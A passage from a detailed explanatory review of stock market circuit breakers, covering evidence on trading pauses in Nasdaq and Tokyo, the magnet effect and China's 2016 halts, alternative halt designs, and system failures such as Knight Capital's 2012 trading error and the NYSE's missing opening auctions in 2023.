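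The pause brought no such gain for falling stocks, even though regulators wrote the rule after a crash. Without a pause, prices after a sharp fall were already close to where they would settle, within the margin of error, and with a pause they were no closer. The calculation leaves out 37 of the 195 pauses because the price had not settled within an hour, and price discovery was probably at its worst in those cases.

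Orders placed during a pause were fairly serious. Traders normally cancel more than 80% of their limit orders on Nasdaq, but they cancelled about 70% of those placed during a pause. More than half of these orders were still in the book when trading resumed, and a trader who only wants to test the market has no reason to leave an order there.

Across all the pauses at the opening in the Tokyo data, about 14% of the initial price move had disappeared by the time trading began. Toyota, for example, closed at 6,309 yen on 12 March 2020, and at 9:00 a.m. the next day the orders matched at 5,850. The exchange delayed the opening by nine minutes while it widened the price range three times, and the shares opened at 5,926. Buyers had recovered about a sixth of the fall before any shares traded.

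Most of the limit orders that arrived during Tokyo's pauses went against the price move, while market orders mostly followed it. Many of the limit orders improved on the current matching price. Hautsch and Horvath also found that waiting orders tended to go against the price move. They suggest that better-informed traders are more willing to bid when faster traders cannot trade against them, though their data do not identify who placed the orders.

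Some of the recovery in Tokyo may only make up for a less accurate starting price. Traders who expect a delayed opening hold their orders back, and Kasahara and Yamada found that a pause made the matching price at 9:00 a worse guide to the day's closing price. The difference had disappeared by the time the stock opened. They describe this as support for price discovery, but they detected no improvement in the opening price. At best, the pause delayed trading by a few minutes without making the opening price less accurate.

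Hautsch and Horvath inferred from the quick convergence on Nasdaq that regulators could shorten the five-minute pause. Older evidence favors longer pauses. Christie, Corwin and Harris (2002) studied Nasdaq halts in 1997 and 1998 and found higher volatility and trading costs when trading resumed after five minutes than when it resumed the next morning. But traders have far more time to absorb news overnight, so the study offers little guidance on choosing between two minutes and five.

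### Why the Nasdaq and Tokyo results differ

The two studies reach opposite conclusions about volatility and spreads, but they compare different things.

| | Nasdaq: Hautsch and Horvath | Tokyo: Kasahara and Yamada |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 195, from 2010 to 2014 | 77,528, from 2014 to 2021 |
| Comparison | Sharp moves in the same stocks before pauses existed | Stocks under the same rule that opened on time |
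| Move that starts a pause | Mostly 5% or 10% | About 1.5% to 3% |
| Time of day | During trading | At the opening |
| Length | Five minutes or more | Three minutes or less in half of cases |
| Volatility in the next half-hour | About twice as high | About 31% lower |
| Spreads | About 20% wider for an hour | 7.6 basis points narrower |

The Nasdaq study compares a market that has a pause rule with one that does not, so its measured effect includes any change the rule causes in how traders behave before a pause begins. The Tokyo study compares paused and unpaused stocks that all traded under the rule, which removes any effect the rule has on both groups. Both studies could therefore be right if a pause calms the stock it stops while the existence of the rule makes sharp moves rougher.

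The pauses also differ in that a Nasdaq pause interrupts a market that is already trading, so orders that would have gone through at once pile up, while a Tokyo pause postpones an auction. The SEC's objection to claims about the market-wide halts of March 2020 applies here too, because a stock that starts trading at 9:03 misses a few of the most volatile minutes of the morning. Those three minutes may account for some of the 31% reduction, but hardly all of it.

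Kasahara and Yamada add that Nasdaq pauses mostly affect small, thinly traded companies, while their own sample consists of large ones. That is true of Nasdaq pauses as a whole, but less true of the 195 pauses Hautsch and Horvath studied, because they kept only actively traded stocks. The Tokyo results also give a reason to doubt that company size matters much, since the reduction in volatility was about the same for the hundred largest companies as for the rest, though it was larger for stocks that traded less often.

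The Tokyo study has the better method, because a stock's price in yen is much closer to random than the difference between 2009 and 2013. The Nasdaq study is closer to the problem regulators faced in 2010, when stocks collapsed in the middle of the day. A confident answer about LULD would require applying the Tokyo method to American pauses, and a price threshold in the plan might allow that. A Tier 2 stock that closes at $3.01 has a 10% band the next day, while one that closes at $2.99 has a 20% band. A researcher could compare such stocks on the same dates, although the results would apply only to very cheap stocks.

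So far, estimates of the effects on volatility and trading costs depend on study design, so neither figure is a reliable measure of the effect of pauses in general. The findings on price discovery are firmer. In both markets, traders used the pause to place orders against the move, and the reopening price was about as accurate as it would have been without a pause. The reduction in extreme trades is also well supported.

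### Pauses in a falling market

Pauses seem to help less when conditions are bad. Kasahara and Yamada split their sample and estimated the reduction in volatility for each group.

| Tokyo stocks and days | Reduction in volatility after a pause |
|---|---|
| Stock rose overnight | 37% |
| Stock fell overnight | 24% |
| Ordinary overnight market moves | 39% |
| The tenth of days with the largest overnight market moves | 16% |

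The benefit was also smaller for stocks that had been among the worst performers the day before. The proposed explanation is that firms hesitate to buy a stock that may keep falling. This fits the order data, because less of the initial move disappeared during pauses that followed a fall than during pauses that followed a rise.

The study's estimates show that a pause helps less when the stock is falling and when the whole market has moved a long way. The study concludes that pauses are weaker in broad market downturns, which goes slightly further than these estimates. The group with the largest market moves includes sharp rises as well as sharp falls, and in a separate test that included both a falling stock and a falling market, the market's direction made no statistically significant difference.

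Trading also takes longer to settle after a pause when there is news about the company. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, a study of pauses under the 2010 breakers, found that trading returned to normal within about 20 minutes without news but stayed unusually heavy and volatile for more than half an hour with it. A pause can give buyers time to notice that a price is wrong, but if the price is right, traders still have to adjust their holdings afterward.

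Single-stock pauses can also affect stocks that keep trading. Jiang and colleagues (2009) found that when one stock was halted, related stocks had heavier trading and wider spreads. Wider spreads make those stocks more expensive to trade, and the spillover weakens any study that uses unpaused stocks as its comparison. On 13 March 2020 nearly every large stock in Tokyo paused at the opening, so the few that opened on time were a poor guide to how an undisturbed market would have traded.

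Market-wide halts leave no unpaused shares for comparison. The earlier studies mostly examine single episodes and report modest results. Lauterbach and Ben-Zion (1993) found that trading halts on the Tel Aviv exchange during the 1987 crash reduced the imbalance between buy and sell orders at the next day's opening, but did not stop the overall decline. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) examined the New York halt of 27 October 1997 and found that traders kept their orders in the book until trading stopped, then withdrew them. Even with the four halts of March 2020, the sample is too small for any statistical method to show much.

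## How traders behave when they expect a halt

When traders expect a halt, they may rush to sell before it starts, and their selling can push the price to a threshold it would otherwise not have reached. If this "magnet effect" is strong, the halt rule contributes to the kind of fall it was meant to contain.

### Why the prospect of a halt lowers the price

Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) gives the standard argument that expecting a halt can make prices more volatile. In his model, some traders have to trade for reasons unrelated to the stock's value, as when a pension fund needs cash. Normally the fund would sell some of its shares now and some later, because smaller sales push the price down less. When the price is near a threshold, a halt could prevent the later sales, so the fund sells more now at a worse price, which makes prices more variable. Traders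 may also move from the main market to a smaller one, shifting both liquidity and volatility there.

Subrahmanyam took the traders' need to sell as given. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) instead modelled investors who choose how much to hold, in a market that works perfectly without a circuit breaker. The figures below come from an earlier version by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), which sets out the mechanism.

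The model covers one trading day and has one stock, which stands for the whole market. In the main example, investors with 90% of the wealth have accurate expectations of how much the stock's value will grow by the close. The other investors expect growth two percentage points lower. The first group borrows to hold more shares than its own money would buy, and the second group lends to the first and sells shares short. If the price falls 5%, the market closes for the rest of the day.

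Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of what the two groups think the stock is worth, weighted by their wealth. If the optimists value it at $100 and the pessimists at $98, the price is:

1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ 100 + 0.1 ÷ 98) ≈ $99.80

Suppose the price has just reached the threshold and trading is about to halt until the close. In the model, the stock's value could fall any distance before anyone can sell again, so an investor with borrowed money could lose everything. The optimists therefore sell until they hold only what their own money can buy. The pessimists have to buy those shares, and they will put all their money into the stock only at the price they think is right. They alone therefore determine the price at the halt, even if they own little of the wealth.

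In a simplified example, a stock starts at $99.80, so the circuit breaker's 5% threshold is $94.81. Without a circuit breaker, the price falls that far only after news that cuts the stock's value by 5%. With one, the price at the halt has to equal the pessimists' valuation, which starts at $98 and reaches $94.81 after news that cuts the value by only about 3.3%, so moderately bad news is enough to cause a halt.

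The difference is smaller in the full model. The optimists lose wealth as the price falls, so the price would move towards the pessimists' view even without a halt. The gap between the two valuations also narrows as the close approaches, because less time remains for growth to differ.

Investors anticipate the halt, so it affects trading before the price reaches the threshold. As the price gets closer, optimistic investors cut their borrowing and hold fewer shares. Without the circuit breaker, they would have borrowed more and bought more shares as the price fell, which would have slowed the fall.

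With a circuit breaker, bad news near the threshold lowers the price both because the stock is worth less and because a halt is more likely, which raises volatility. In the example, the stock's value has a daily volatility of 3%, and without a circuit breaker the price's volatility never exceeds about 3.2%. With one, the price's volatility at the threshold reaches 6% if the price gets there a quarter of the way through the day, and 4.5% if it gets there three-quarters of the way through. The higher volatility makes the price more likely to hit the threshold in the next ten or thirty minutes, which is the magnet effect.

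In the model, the pessimists also determine the price at halts after a rise, so, unexpectedly, the prospect of such a halt holds the price down and reduces volatility. Only a falling market is drawn towards its threshold in this model.

The figures are sensitive to the assumption that investors fear an almost unlimited fall while the market is closed. Chen and colleagues also tried a version in which the stock's value moved in 500 small steps a day and so could fall only by a limited amount, which let the optimists keep some of their debt during a closure. In that version, the circuit breaker still lowered the price and raised volatility when the optimists had 30% or 60% of the wealth. When they had 90%, as in the main example, it raised the price and lowered volatility. The jump from 3.2% to 6% therefore depends on an assumption that is strong for a closure of a few hours, and stronger still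 for the 15-minute halts in the United States.

### When a halt leaves investors better off

A halt prevents some trades that benefit both sides, as when a fund that holds too many shares passes the risk to someone better able to bear it. It also prevents trades that happen because one side is wrong. The pessimists in the example lose money on average by betting against a stock they have misjudged, and a closure limits their losses. With a circuit breaker, the rational investors end the day with 90.36% of the wealth on average, compared with 90.43% without one. In the published version, Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit breaker can raise or lower overall welfare, depending on whether investors trade mainly to share risk or mainly on mistaken beliefs.

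In the example, the circuit breaker also makes it rarer for the day's highest and lowest prices to differ by more than 6.5%, but more common for them to differ by 4.5% to 6.5%. That could be a good trade-off where lenders demand more collateral during the day, because the largest falls force borrowers to sell.

The fear of being unable to sell can also be a reason for halts. In the model in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, traders sell early because they fear a later rush of selling. If the rush never comes, the early selling was wasteful, and a halt that prevented it would have helped. But a regulator may be unable to tell these traders from others who need to sell at once. The best threshold therefore depends on which kind of seller is more likely, and it should be loose when many people need to trade immediately.

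### Evidence from the E-mini

Circuit breakers trip so rarely that it is hard to test them reliably, according to *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the UK government. To get around this, Chen and colleagues studied how the market behaves as it approaches a threshold. They used E-mini trade records from 2013 to 2020 to calculate how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. If the S&P 500 is down 5%, for example, the 7% halt is two percentage points away.

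Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that volatility rose as the market neared the threshold, and rose faster close to it. Trading also became unusually heavy, and sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises. The model predicts all three effects.

As with pauses in single stocks, some of this volatility would occur without the rule, because an index gets close to its threshold only after a large fall. The acceleration near the threshold is better evidence of the rule's effect, but it comes from only a few days, and the four on which the S&P 500 fell 7% were all in the first weeks of the pandemic. The test supports the model but does not show how much of the volatility the rule caused.

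### China, January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker after the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 45% between June and August 2015. The China Securities Regulatory Commission consulted on the rule in September, announced it on 4 December and brought it into force on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the index in either direction from the previous close would stop trading in shares and index futures for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would stop it for the rest of the day.

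The first trading day was Monday 4 January. China's market is open four hours a day, from 9:30 to 11:30 a.m. and from 1:00 to 3:00 p.m.

| | Monday 4 January | Thursday 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading stops | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading time since the open | 2 hours 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Trading restarts | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes for the day | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |
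| Trading time after the restart | About 6 minutes | About 1 minute |

On 7 January investors could trade for only about 13 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day, after four trading days in which the market had lost more than 10% of its value.

Traders seem to have sold faster on the Thursday because of what they had learned on the Monday. They now knew that a 5% halt could be followed within minutes by a closure until the next morning, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had to do so at once. The timing fits the magnet effect very well, but investors may simply have wanted to get out of a market that had crashed a few months earlier.

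Jian, Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. They used second-by-second records of index futures and looked for three signs of a magnet effect as the index fell towards a threshold: a higher chance of further falls, higher ordinary volatility, and price jumps, which are sudden moves too large for ordinary volatility to explain.

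They found only the jumps, which became more likely as the index neared a threshold, even after they controlled for liquidity, volatility and recent price changes. In a period without circuit breakers, when the index had moved far enough to trigger one, distance from the same threshold made no significant difference to the chance of a jump. Traders also demanded more liquidity as a halt approached, but the supply of orders did not change significantly.

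This is the best evidence that the Chinese rule changed behaviour, because the comparison period addresses the objection that trading is always turbulent during large falls. It also fits Chen's model better than it might seem to, because Jian and colleagues removed jumps from their measure of volatility, so a rise in total volatility near the threshold could show up in their results only as more jumps. But the rule lasted four days and the market hit its thresholds on two of them, so a single unusual morning heavily influences the results.

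Other studies of the same days also reach unfavourable conclusions. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts delayed price discovery and contributed to volatility and speculation. Hu and Ming (2025), in *When Do Circuit Breakers Stabilize Markets?*, found that volatility increased significantly when the circuit breakers tripped. In their theoretical model, circuit breakers calm the market after mild shocks but amplify severe ones, which are the shocks they are intended for.

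### Markets that slow down near a threshold

Elsewhere, the magnet effect is often absent. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) covers 3,271 volatility interruptions, the short automatic pauses that European exchanges use for single securities, on two major venues. As the price neared the threshold, trading gradually became less aggressive, lighter and less volatile, the opposite of what would be expected if traders were rushing to beat the pause. Before pauses triggered by a fall, the price even began to reverse. The results were similar whether high-frequency traders were more or less active.

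Wan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets*, found the same pattern in China. Most shares there cannot trade more than 10% above or below the previous day's close. They studied every day from 2000 to 2011 on which a share hit this limit after the open, and estimated the chance that each trade would move the price closer to it. Trading cooled before both limits, and more strongly before the lower one. In falling markets, the average price fall per trade shrank from 0.072% fourteen trades before the lower limit to 0.050% on the last trade before it.

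Part of that slowdown may be mechanical. A share 0.05% above its limit cannot fall by 0.07%, so price moves have to shrink near the limit. Even so, Wan and colleagues studied only days on which the price reached the limit, which should have made a magnet effect easier to find.

Earlier studies are just as divided. In *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, Sifat and Mohamad (2020) attribute the disagreement to differences between exchanges' rules, the rarity of market-wide halts, and the use of daily prices, which do not show what traders do in the last minutes before a halt. But the studies by Clapham and by Jian and colleagues both used detailed trading data, so poor data cannot explain why their findings differ.

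The dominance of individual investors in Chinese trading is a popular explanation for January 2016 because they may panic more easily, but it cannot account for the episode alone. Individuals also traded heavily in the Chinese shares that slowed down as they approached their limits. Wan and colleagues infer that institutions and professional individual investors help to cool trading near the limit, but they also cite a study of the Tehran exchange, by Shams and colleagues, in which institutions contributed more to the magnet effect than other investors did.

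The spacing of the thresholds explains China's second halt better than a rush to sell does. Suppose a market with a daily volatility of 3%, whose moves are independent of one another, reopens after a first halt with a full day of trading ahead. The chance that it will fall a given further distance at some point that day is about twice the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds that distance divided by the volatility. That is about 50% for the two points between China's thresholds, and about 5% for a gap of six points, as in the current United States rule. China's second halt was therefore quite likely once the first had happened, even if nobody rushed to sell.

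Experience in the United States fits this. In October 1997 the two halt thresholds were only about 2.6 percentage points apart, and the Dow reached the second one 24 minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. In March 2020, none of the four restarts was followed by a second halt that day.

The spacing between the thresholds helps explain why the second halt was easier to trigger, but it doesn't explain as well why the halt came so soon. In the illustration, the market typically moves about 0.5% in six minutes and 0.2% in one. The CSI 300 fell about 2% in six minutes on one day and in one minute on the other. The market was more volatile than usual on both days, but a 2% fall in one minute still suggests a rush to sell.

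The length of the closure probably matters too. An investor caught in a European interruption of a few minutes loses little by waiting. China's second threshold stopped trading in all shares until the next morning, so investors could not sell something else instead. China combined thresholds set close together, a long closure and a market-wide halt, and two days of data are too little to separate their effects, so the practical lesson is to avoid the combination.

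### Choosing a different trigger

Widening the thresholds is the simplest change. Chen argues that regulators should set them in relation to a market's normal volatility, so China should have had wider thresholds than the United States, not narrower ones. He and his co-authors also warn that if a threshold attracts prices, records from before the rule will understate how often the market would hit it, especially if the threshold is tight. China's exchanges had tested their design on prices from 2015, when no market-wide halt existed. A very wide threshold, however, may trigger too rarely. In May 2010, the Dow fell 9% without triggering a market-wide halt.

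A second option is to base halts on something other than the size of the fall. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) models investors who estimate the chance of a halt and trade accordingly. In the model, a price threshold draws the price towards it, and triggering the halt at a set level of volatility instead lessens the problem. The intuitive reason is that a steady fall on bad news no longer brings a halt closer. But the result is purely theoretical, and traders can watch volatility as easily as prices. If fear of a halt makes them trade more frantically, volatility rises towards its own threshold.

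Chen likewise doubts that a price level alone is a good trigger and would look for direct evidence of disorderly trading. He saw no obvious signs of it as the S&P 500 approached its thresholds in March 2020, and he thinks the market would probably have managed without the halts.

Price triggers have a particular problem with scheduled news. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, studied cases in which the release of economic figures set off an automatic halt in the E-mini. Because surprising figures should move prices sharply, Winkelmann and Yao compared each price change with the change that other observable factors implied. The E-mini mostly overshot the implied change. They conclude that simple, transparent rules stop news from being priced when it arrives and give traders bad incentives. A trigger that ignored scheduled releases would avoid some of these halts, but it would leave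 the market unprotected at times when orders are often scarce.

Exchanges could also keep the threshold secret or draw it at random within a range, so that traders can't rush to trade ahead of a known level. Clapham's results give little reason to expect secrecy to help, since trading slowed in the same way before disclosed and undisclosed thresholds. Those results may not apply to a market-wide halt, where the magnet effect may be real. Even there, a trader who knows only that trading will halt after a fall of between 5% and 8% may sell at 4%, which spreads the rush over a wider range without removing it. Investors would also find it harder to plan, and regulators would find it harder to show that a halt followed the rule.

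### Slower trading without a threshold

The magnet effect needs a point at which trading changes abruptly. A market that always trades more slowly has no such point.

Ananth Madhavan proposed in 1992 that a market under stress should switch from continuous trading to periodic auctions instead of halting. As Sifat and Mohamad explain, he argued that auctions can keep producing prices when dealers refuse to trade, and those prices give others the information they need to return. The switch would still need a trigger, which he would have based on recent volume and spreads.

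With frequent batch auctions, an exchange would trade by auction all the time. It would collect orders for a fraction of a second, match them all at one price, and start again. A trader a few microseconds faster than a rival would gain almost nothing, since both orders would go into the same auction. A burst of sell orders would meet all the buyers who arrive in that interval, instead of using up the bids one by one as in May 2010. If there were too few buyers, though, the price would still fall from one auction to the next, and with an auction every tenth of a second, people would not have time to think.

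*Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) describes a proposal by Albert "Pete" Kyle, who worked on the Brady report after the 1987 crash, to slow the orders themselves. A trader would send one order with a total quantity and a maximum speed, and the market would fill it gradually. Traders would no longer need programs that split a large order into small pieces and keep adjusting the price.

On 6 May 2010, the mutual fund company's algorithm sold an average of 3,750 E-mini contracts a minute. The same sale spread evenly over five hours would have come to 250 a minute. That slower sale would also have had a fixed maximum speed, however much the other firms traded among themselves.

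Traders choose the maximum speed of their own gradual orders, and a frightened investor can set a high one, so these orders would protect the market better against a careless seller than against a panic. Exchanges would probably have to adopt them together. If one venue kept trading at full speed, sellers in a hurry would go there, much as traders in Subrahmanyam's model move to the smaller market. Kyle's plan had not gained much momentum among regulators by late 2024, according to Frazier.

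## Failures that price triggers miss or that the halting system causes

Price bands, trading pauses and market-wide halts respond to prices, so a fault that loses money without moving prices far or fast enough will not trigger any of them. These safeguards also rely on computers to calculate thresholds, send messages and run auctions, and a fault in those computers can stop trading in stocks that had nothing wrong with them.

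### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in United States shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its order router, SMARS, traded shares that no customer had asked for. This went on for about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The fullest account is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

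SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight had written code for a new NYSE program for small investors' orders, which started that day. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

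Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. After that, an order that activated Power Peg would make it trade without a limit.

On 27 July 2012, Knight began installing the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

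Knight could have caught the mistake before the market opened. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., one of its systems sent 97 emails to a group of employees, each naming SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the employees generally did not read them.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders with the flag set, and for each one it kept sending out smaller orders without stopping. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for 397 million shares, averaging about 19,000 trades per customer order and roughly 1,500 trades a second. By the end, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

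Senior staff could see almost at once that something was wrong. A large position was building up in the "33 Account", which held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. Because the account also held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The firm's main monitoring screen showed positions without their limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

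Knight's technology team then looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. That was a reasonable guess, since the trouble had begun on the new code's first day. But those servers still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so more orders set off the same fault. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the losses whatever the cause, but Knight had given its staff no instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

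### Why the breakers hardly noticed

Only a handful of the 154 stocks tripped a single-stock breaker. The breakers introduced in 2010 did not operate until 9:45 a.m., so they were off for the first third of the episode. After that, a large company's shares had to move 10% within five minutes to trip one, and by 2012 the threshold for most smaller companies was 30%. In 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, but a move spread over 45 minutes may not be large enough in any five minutes to trip a breaker.

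In about half of the 154 stocks, either the price moved by 5% or less or Knight did no more than a fifth of the trading. Tighter thresholds would therefore have missed much of the damage. The market-wide halt would have helped even less, because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in nearly equal amounts, so the effects on an index largely cancelled out.

A pause would also have stopped trading in only one stock for five minutes, while SMARS went on trading the other 153. Knight's losses came from the size of its positions, which no exchange's price trigger measures.

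The fault was obvious in Knight's own records, which showed 212 orders coming in and millions going out. The SEC pointed out that Knight had no control that compared the two. Knight did limit its order prices to within 9.5% of the market, but the limit did not apply to orders that had arrived before the opening for the opening auction, as these 212 had. Another part of the firm already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies that lost too much money, but the router had none.

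Exchanges cancelled very few of the trades because the 30% threshold for events affecting many stocks applied. The NYSE cancelled trades in just six stocks. The remaining trades stood at their original prices for Knight and for other investors.

### Checks before an order leaves the firm

A rule aimed at this kind of error was already in force. The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, on 3 November 2010, six months after the flash crash. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a private trading system, including those that let customers use their access. It also covers brokers that run private trading systems and give non-brokers direct access to them. The SEC meant it to end "naked" access, in which a customer's orders reached the exchange without passing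 through the broker's checks.

The rule requires a broker to have controls "reasonably designed" to do the following:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a credit or capital limit set beforehand;
- reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones;
- block orders that break trading rules, or that the customer is not allowed to place.

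The broker must also keep a written description of the controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Brokers had to follow most of the rule from 14 July 2011, but the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2011) postponed some requirements until 30 November 2011.

Knight believed that it complied with the rule. Its compliance department had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is not what the rule requires. He had not noticed the difference, and the eight senior employees whose reports he relied on also thought the firm complied.

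Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and sent out prices based on it when the market opened on Monday, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a line to a checklist, but it did not check whether other systems could also send out orders by mistake.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in October 2013, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the error had already cost the firm, so it probably added little incentive to be careful. The detailed public account of the failure was more useful because other firms could compare it with their own systems.

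Later cases show that a firm can have a control but set it too loosely to have any effect. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million over errors that had disrupted trading at least 15 times. The SEC found that Merrill's limit on a single order was 5 million shares for one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day.

These cases are poor evidence of how many brokers comply. The SEC usually learns of a weak control because an accident exposes it, so a firm with the same weakness but no accident is usually missing from the record. Annual certificates are not reliable evidence either, since Knight's chief executive signed one less than five months before the failure.

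### Kill switches

A kill switch cuts off one firm's or one program's orders and leaves the rest of the market running. The market access rule does not require a kill switch by name, but a capital limit that automatically blocks further orders has the same effect.

Even a loose position limit would have helped at Knight. The firm built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $148 million a minute. If the positions grew steadily, a $500 million limit would have stopped the router in under three and a half minutes, and a proportional loss would have been about $35 million. The 33 Account's $2 million limit would have tripped in about a second if Knight had connected it to an automatic control.

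A limit that tight might also have tripped on ordinary days, because the account temporarily held all sorts of unmatched trades. Blocking a firm's orders also causes problems. Its customers cannot trade, and a firm partway through a hedge may have bought one security and be unable to sell the other. If the firm is a market maker, everyone else loses the prices it was offering, as happened on 6 May 2010 when firms' own systems paused.

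Part of the solution is to disconnect as little as possible. SMARS, Knight's order router, accounted for about 1% of trading in United States shares, compared with about 10% for Knight as a whole. Disconnecting it would have inconvenienced some customers for the morning but had little effect on the market.

A switch that depends on a person also needs clear instructions. Knight's senior staff saw the positions at the opening, but the orders continued for about 45 minutes. An employee who wrongly cuts off the firm's trading causes a visible loss, so it is easier to spend another few minutes looking for the source of the problem. A firm can remove the temptation to wait by deciding beforehand how large an unexplained position must be to justify disconnecting.

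Exchanges also offer members controls that block or cancel their orders. PRIA's *NYSE Speeds Up Brokers' Safety Nets on the Floor*, a summary of a March 2025 filing, explains that the NYSE's controls supplement a broker's own and do not satisfy the market access rule by themselves. The responsibility therefore stays with the firm, which knows what its customers asked for. An exchange sees only the orders that arrive, and many of Knight's would have looked normal one at a time.

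### Regulation SCI and the missing auctions of January 2023

The market access rule covers brokers. Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which the SEC adopted in November 2014, covers exchanges, FINRA, the data processors that publish prices and price bands, some private trading systems and some clearing agencies.

These organisations must have written policies to keep their systems reliable and secure, and must monitor those systems for faults. They must report serious faults to the SEC immediately. The SEC treats some systems, including those that open trading on the exchange where a stock is listed, as critical because the whole market depends on them.

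On 24 January 2023 the NYSE failed to hold opening auctions for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), the failure began with maintenance on the exchange's backup trading system the evening before. When staff finished, they sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off, so the backup kept running.

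| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 11:00 p.m., 23 January | An automatic check on the backup system fails, and staff mark it as resolved without a full investigation |
| From 1:01 a.m. | The backup system connects to the data processor and sends empty quotes for 2,824 securities |
| 1:48 a.m. | Staff realise that both systems are running, shut down the backup and restart the main system |
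| About 3:33 a.m. | Staff believe that they have solved every problem |
| 9:30 a.m. | The NYSE starts trading the 2,824 securities without an auction |
| 9:48 a.m. | The NYSE publishes the status "normal" |
| 9:50 a.m. | An SEC official calls, and the NYSE attributes the trading pauses to a client's quotes |
| About 10:09 a.m. | Staff discover that some auctions did not take place |
| 10:21 a.m. | The NYSE tells its members |
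| 10:53 a.m. | Staff still do not know how many securities are affected |

The empty quotes had a price and quantity of zero. The NYSE normally sends its first quote for a stock only after the opening auction, so its software treated any quote as a sign that the auction was over. The overnight restart cleared this false information from the main system, but another NYSE system had stored it and immediately sent it back.

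Without an auction, each stock's first trade was the first match between orders left in the book. The book could be nearly empty because orders meant only for the auction had been cancelled automatically. The first trade also set the reference price for the price bands. In 84 stocks, that price was so far from the real price that the band excluded the prices at which investors wanted to trade, and trading paused.

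The pauses did some good because each ended with a reopening auction, run by the NYSE's market makers, which gave those 84 stocks the auction they had missed. The pauses were also an early sign of the fault. Staff looked into them within minutes and correctly confirmed that quotes had stayed at the edge of the bands long enough to cause a pause. They did not ask why the bands were in the wrong place, because they assumed that the opening auctions had happened. Their screens showed whether a stock was open, but not how it had opened.

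The NYSE later decided to cancel 4,341 trades in 251 securities, Goodkind reports in *New York Stock Exchange blames ‘manual error’ for trading glitch*. Trading had paused in 84 stocks, so at least 167 of the 251 securities never paused, although some of their trades were bad enough to cancel. One company's share price swung by more than 27% within milliseconds of the opening. The NYSE also marked about 1,369 trades in the 84 paused stocks as aberrant so that they would not count towards the day's highest or lowest price, according to its statement in Markets Media (2023).

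The NYSE paid its members more than $5.77 million for trading losses, and in March 2026 it agreed to a $9 million penalty. The SEC's main charge was that the exchange had no written procedure for checking whether its auctions had taken place. The NYSE now checks this directly and requires a second person to approve any decision to override a failed system check. Its trading system also keeps its own record of auctions instead of inferring from quotes that they took place.

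That was more than eight years after the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, and the NYSE had written procedures under it. Like Knight's compliance staff, the people who wrote them had covered only the failures they anticipated. In March 2018 the NYSE had become the first exchange the SEC charged under the regulation, in a case that also involved its backup arrangements. The regulation has produced better records of what went wrong and quicker reports to the SEC, but the NYSE still took 39 minutes to notice that more than four-fifths of its auctions had not happened.

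### The wrong price bands of 3 June 2024

In January 2023 the price bands were wrong because of a bad opening price. On 3 June 2024 the fault was in the data processor. The Consolidated Tape Association (CTA), the group of exchanges and FINRA that oversees the processor, reported a problem with price bands between 9:30 and 10:27 a.m. that "may have been related to a new software release". The CTA fixed it by switching to a second data centre that still ran the old version, according to Global Trading's *Falling like dominoes* (2024).

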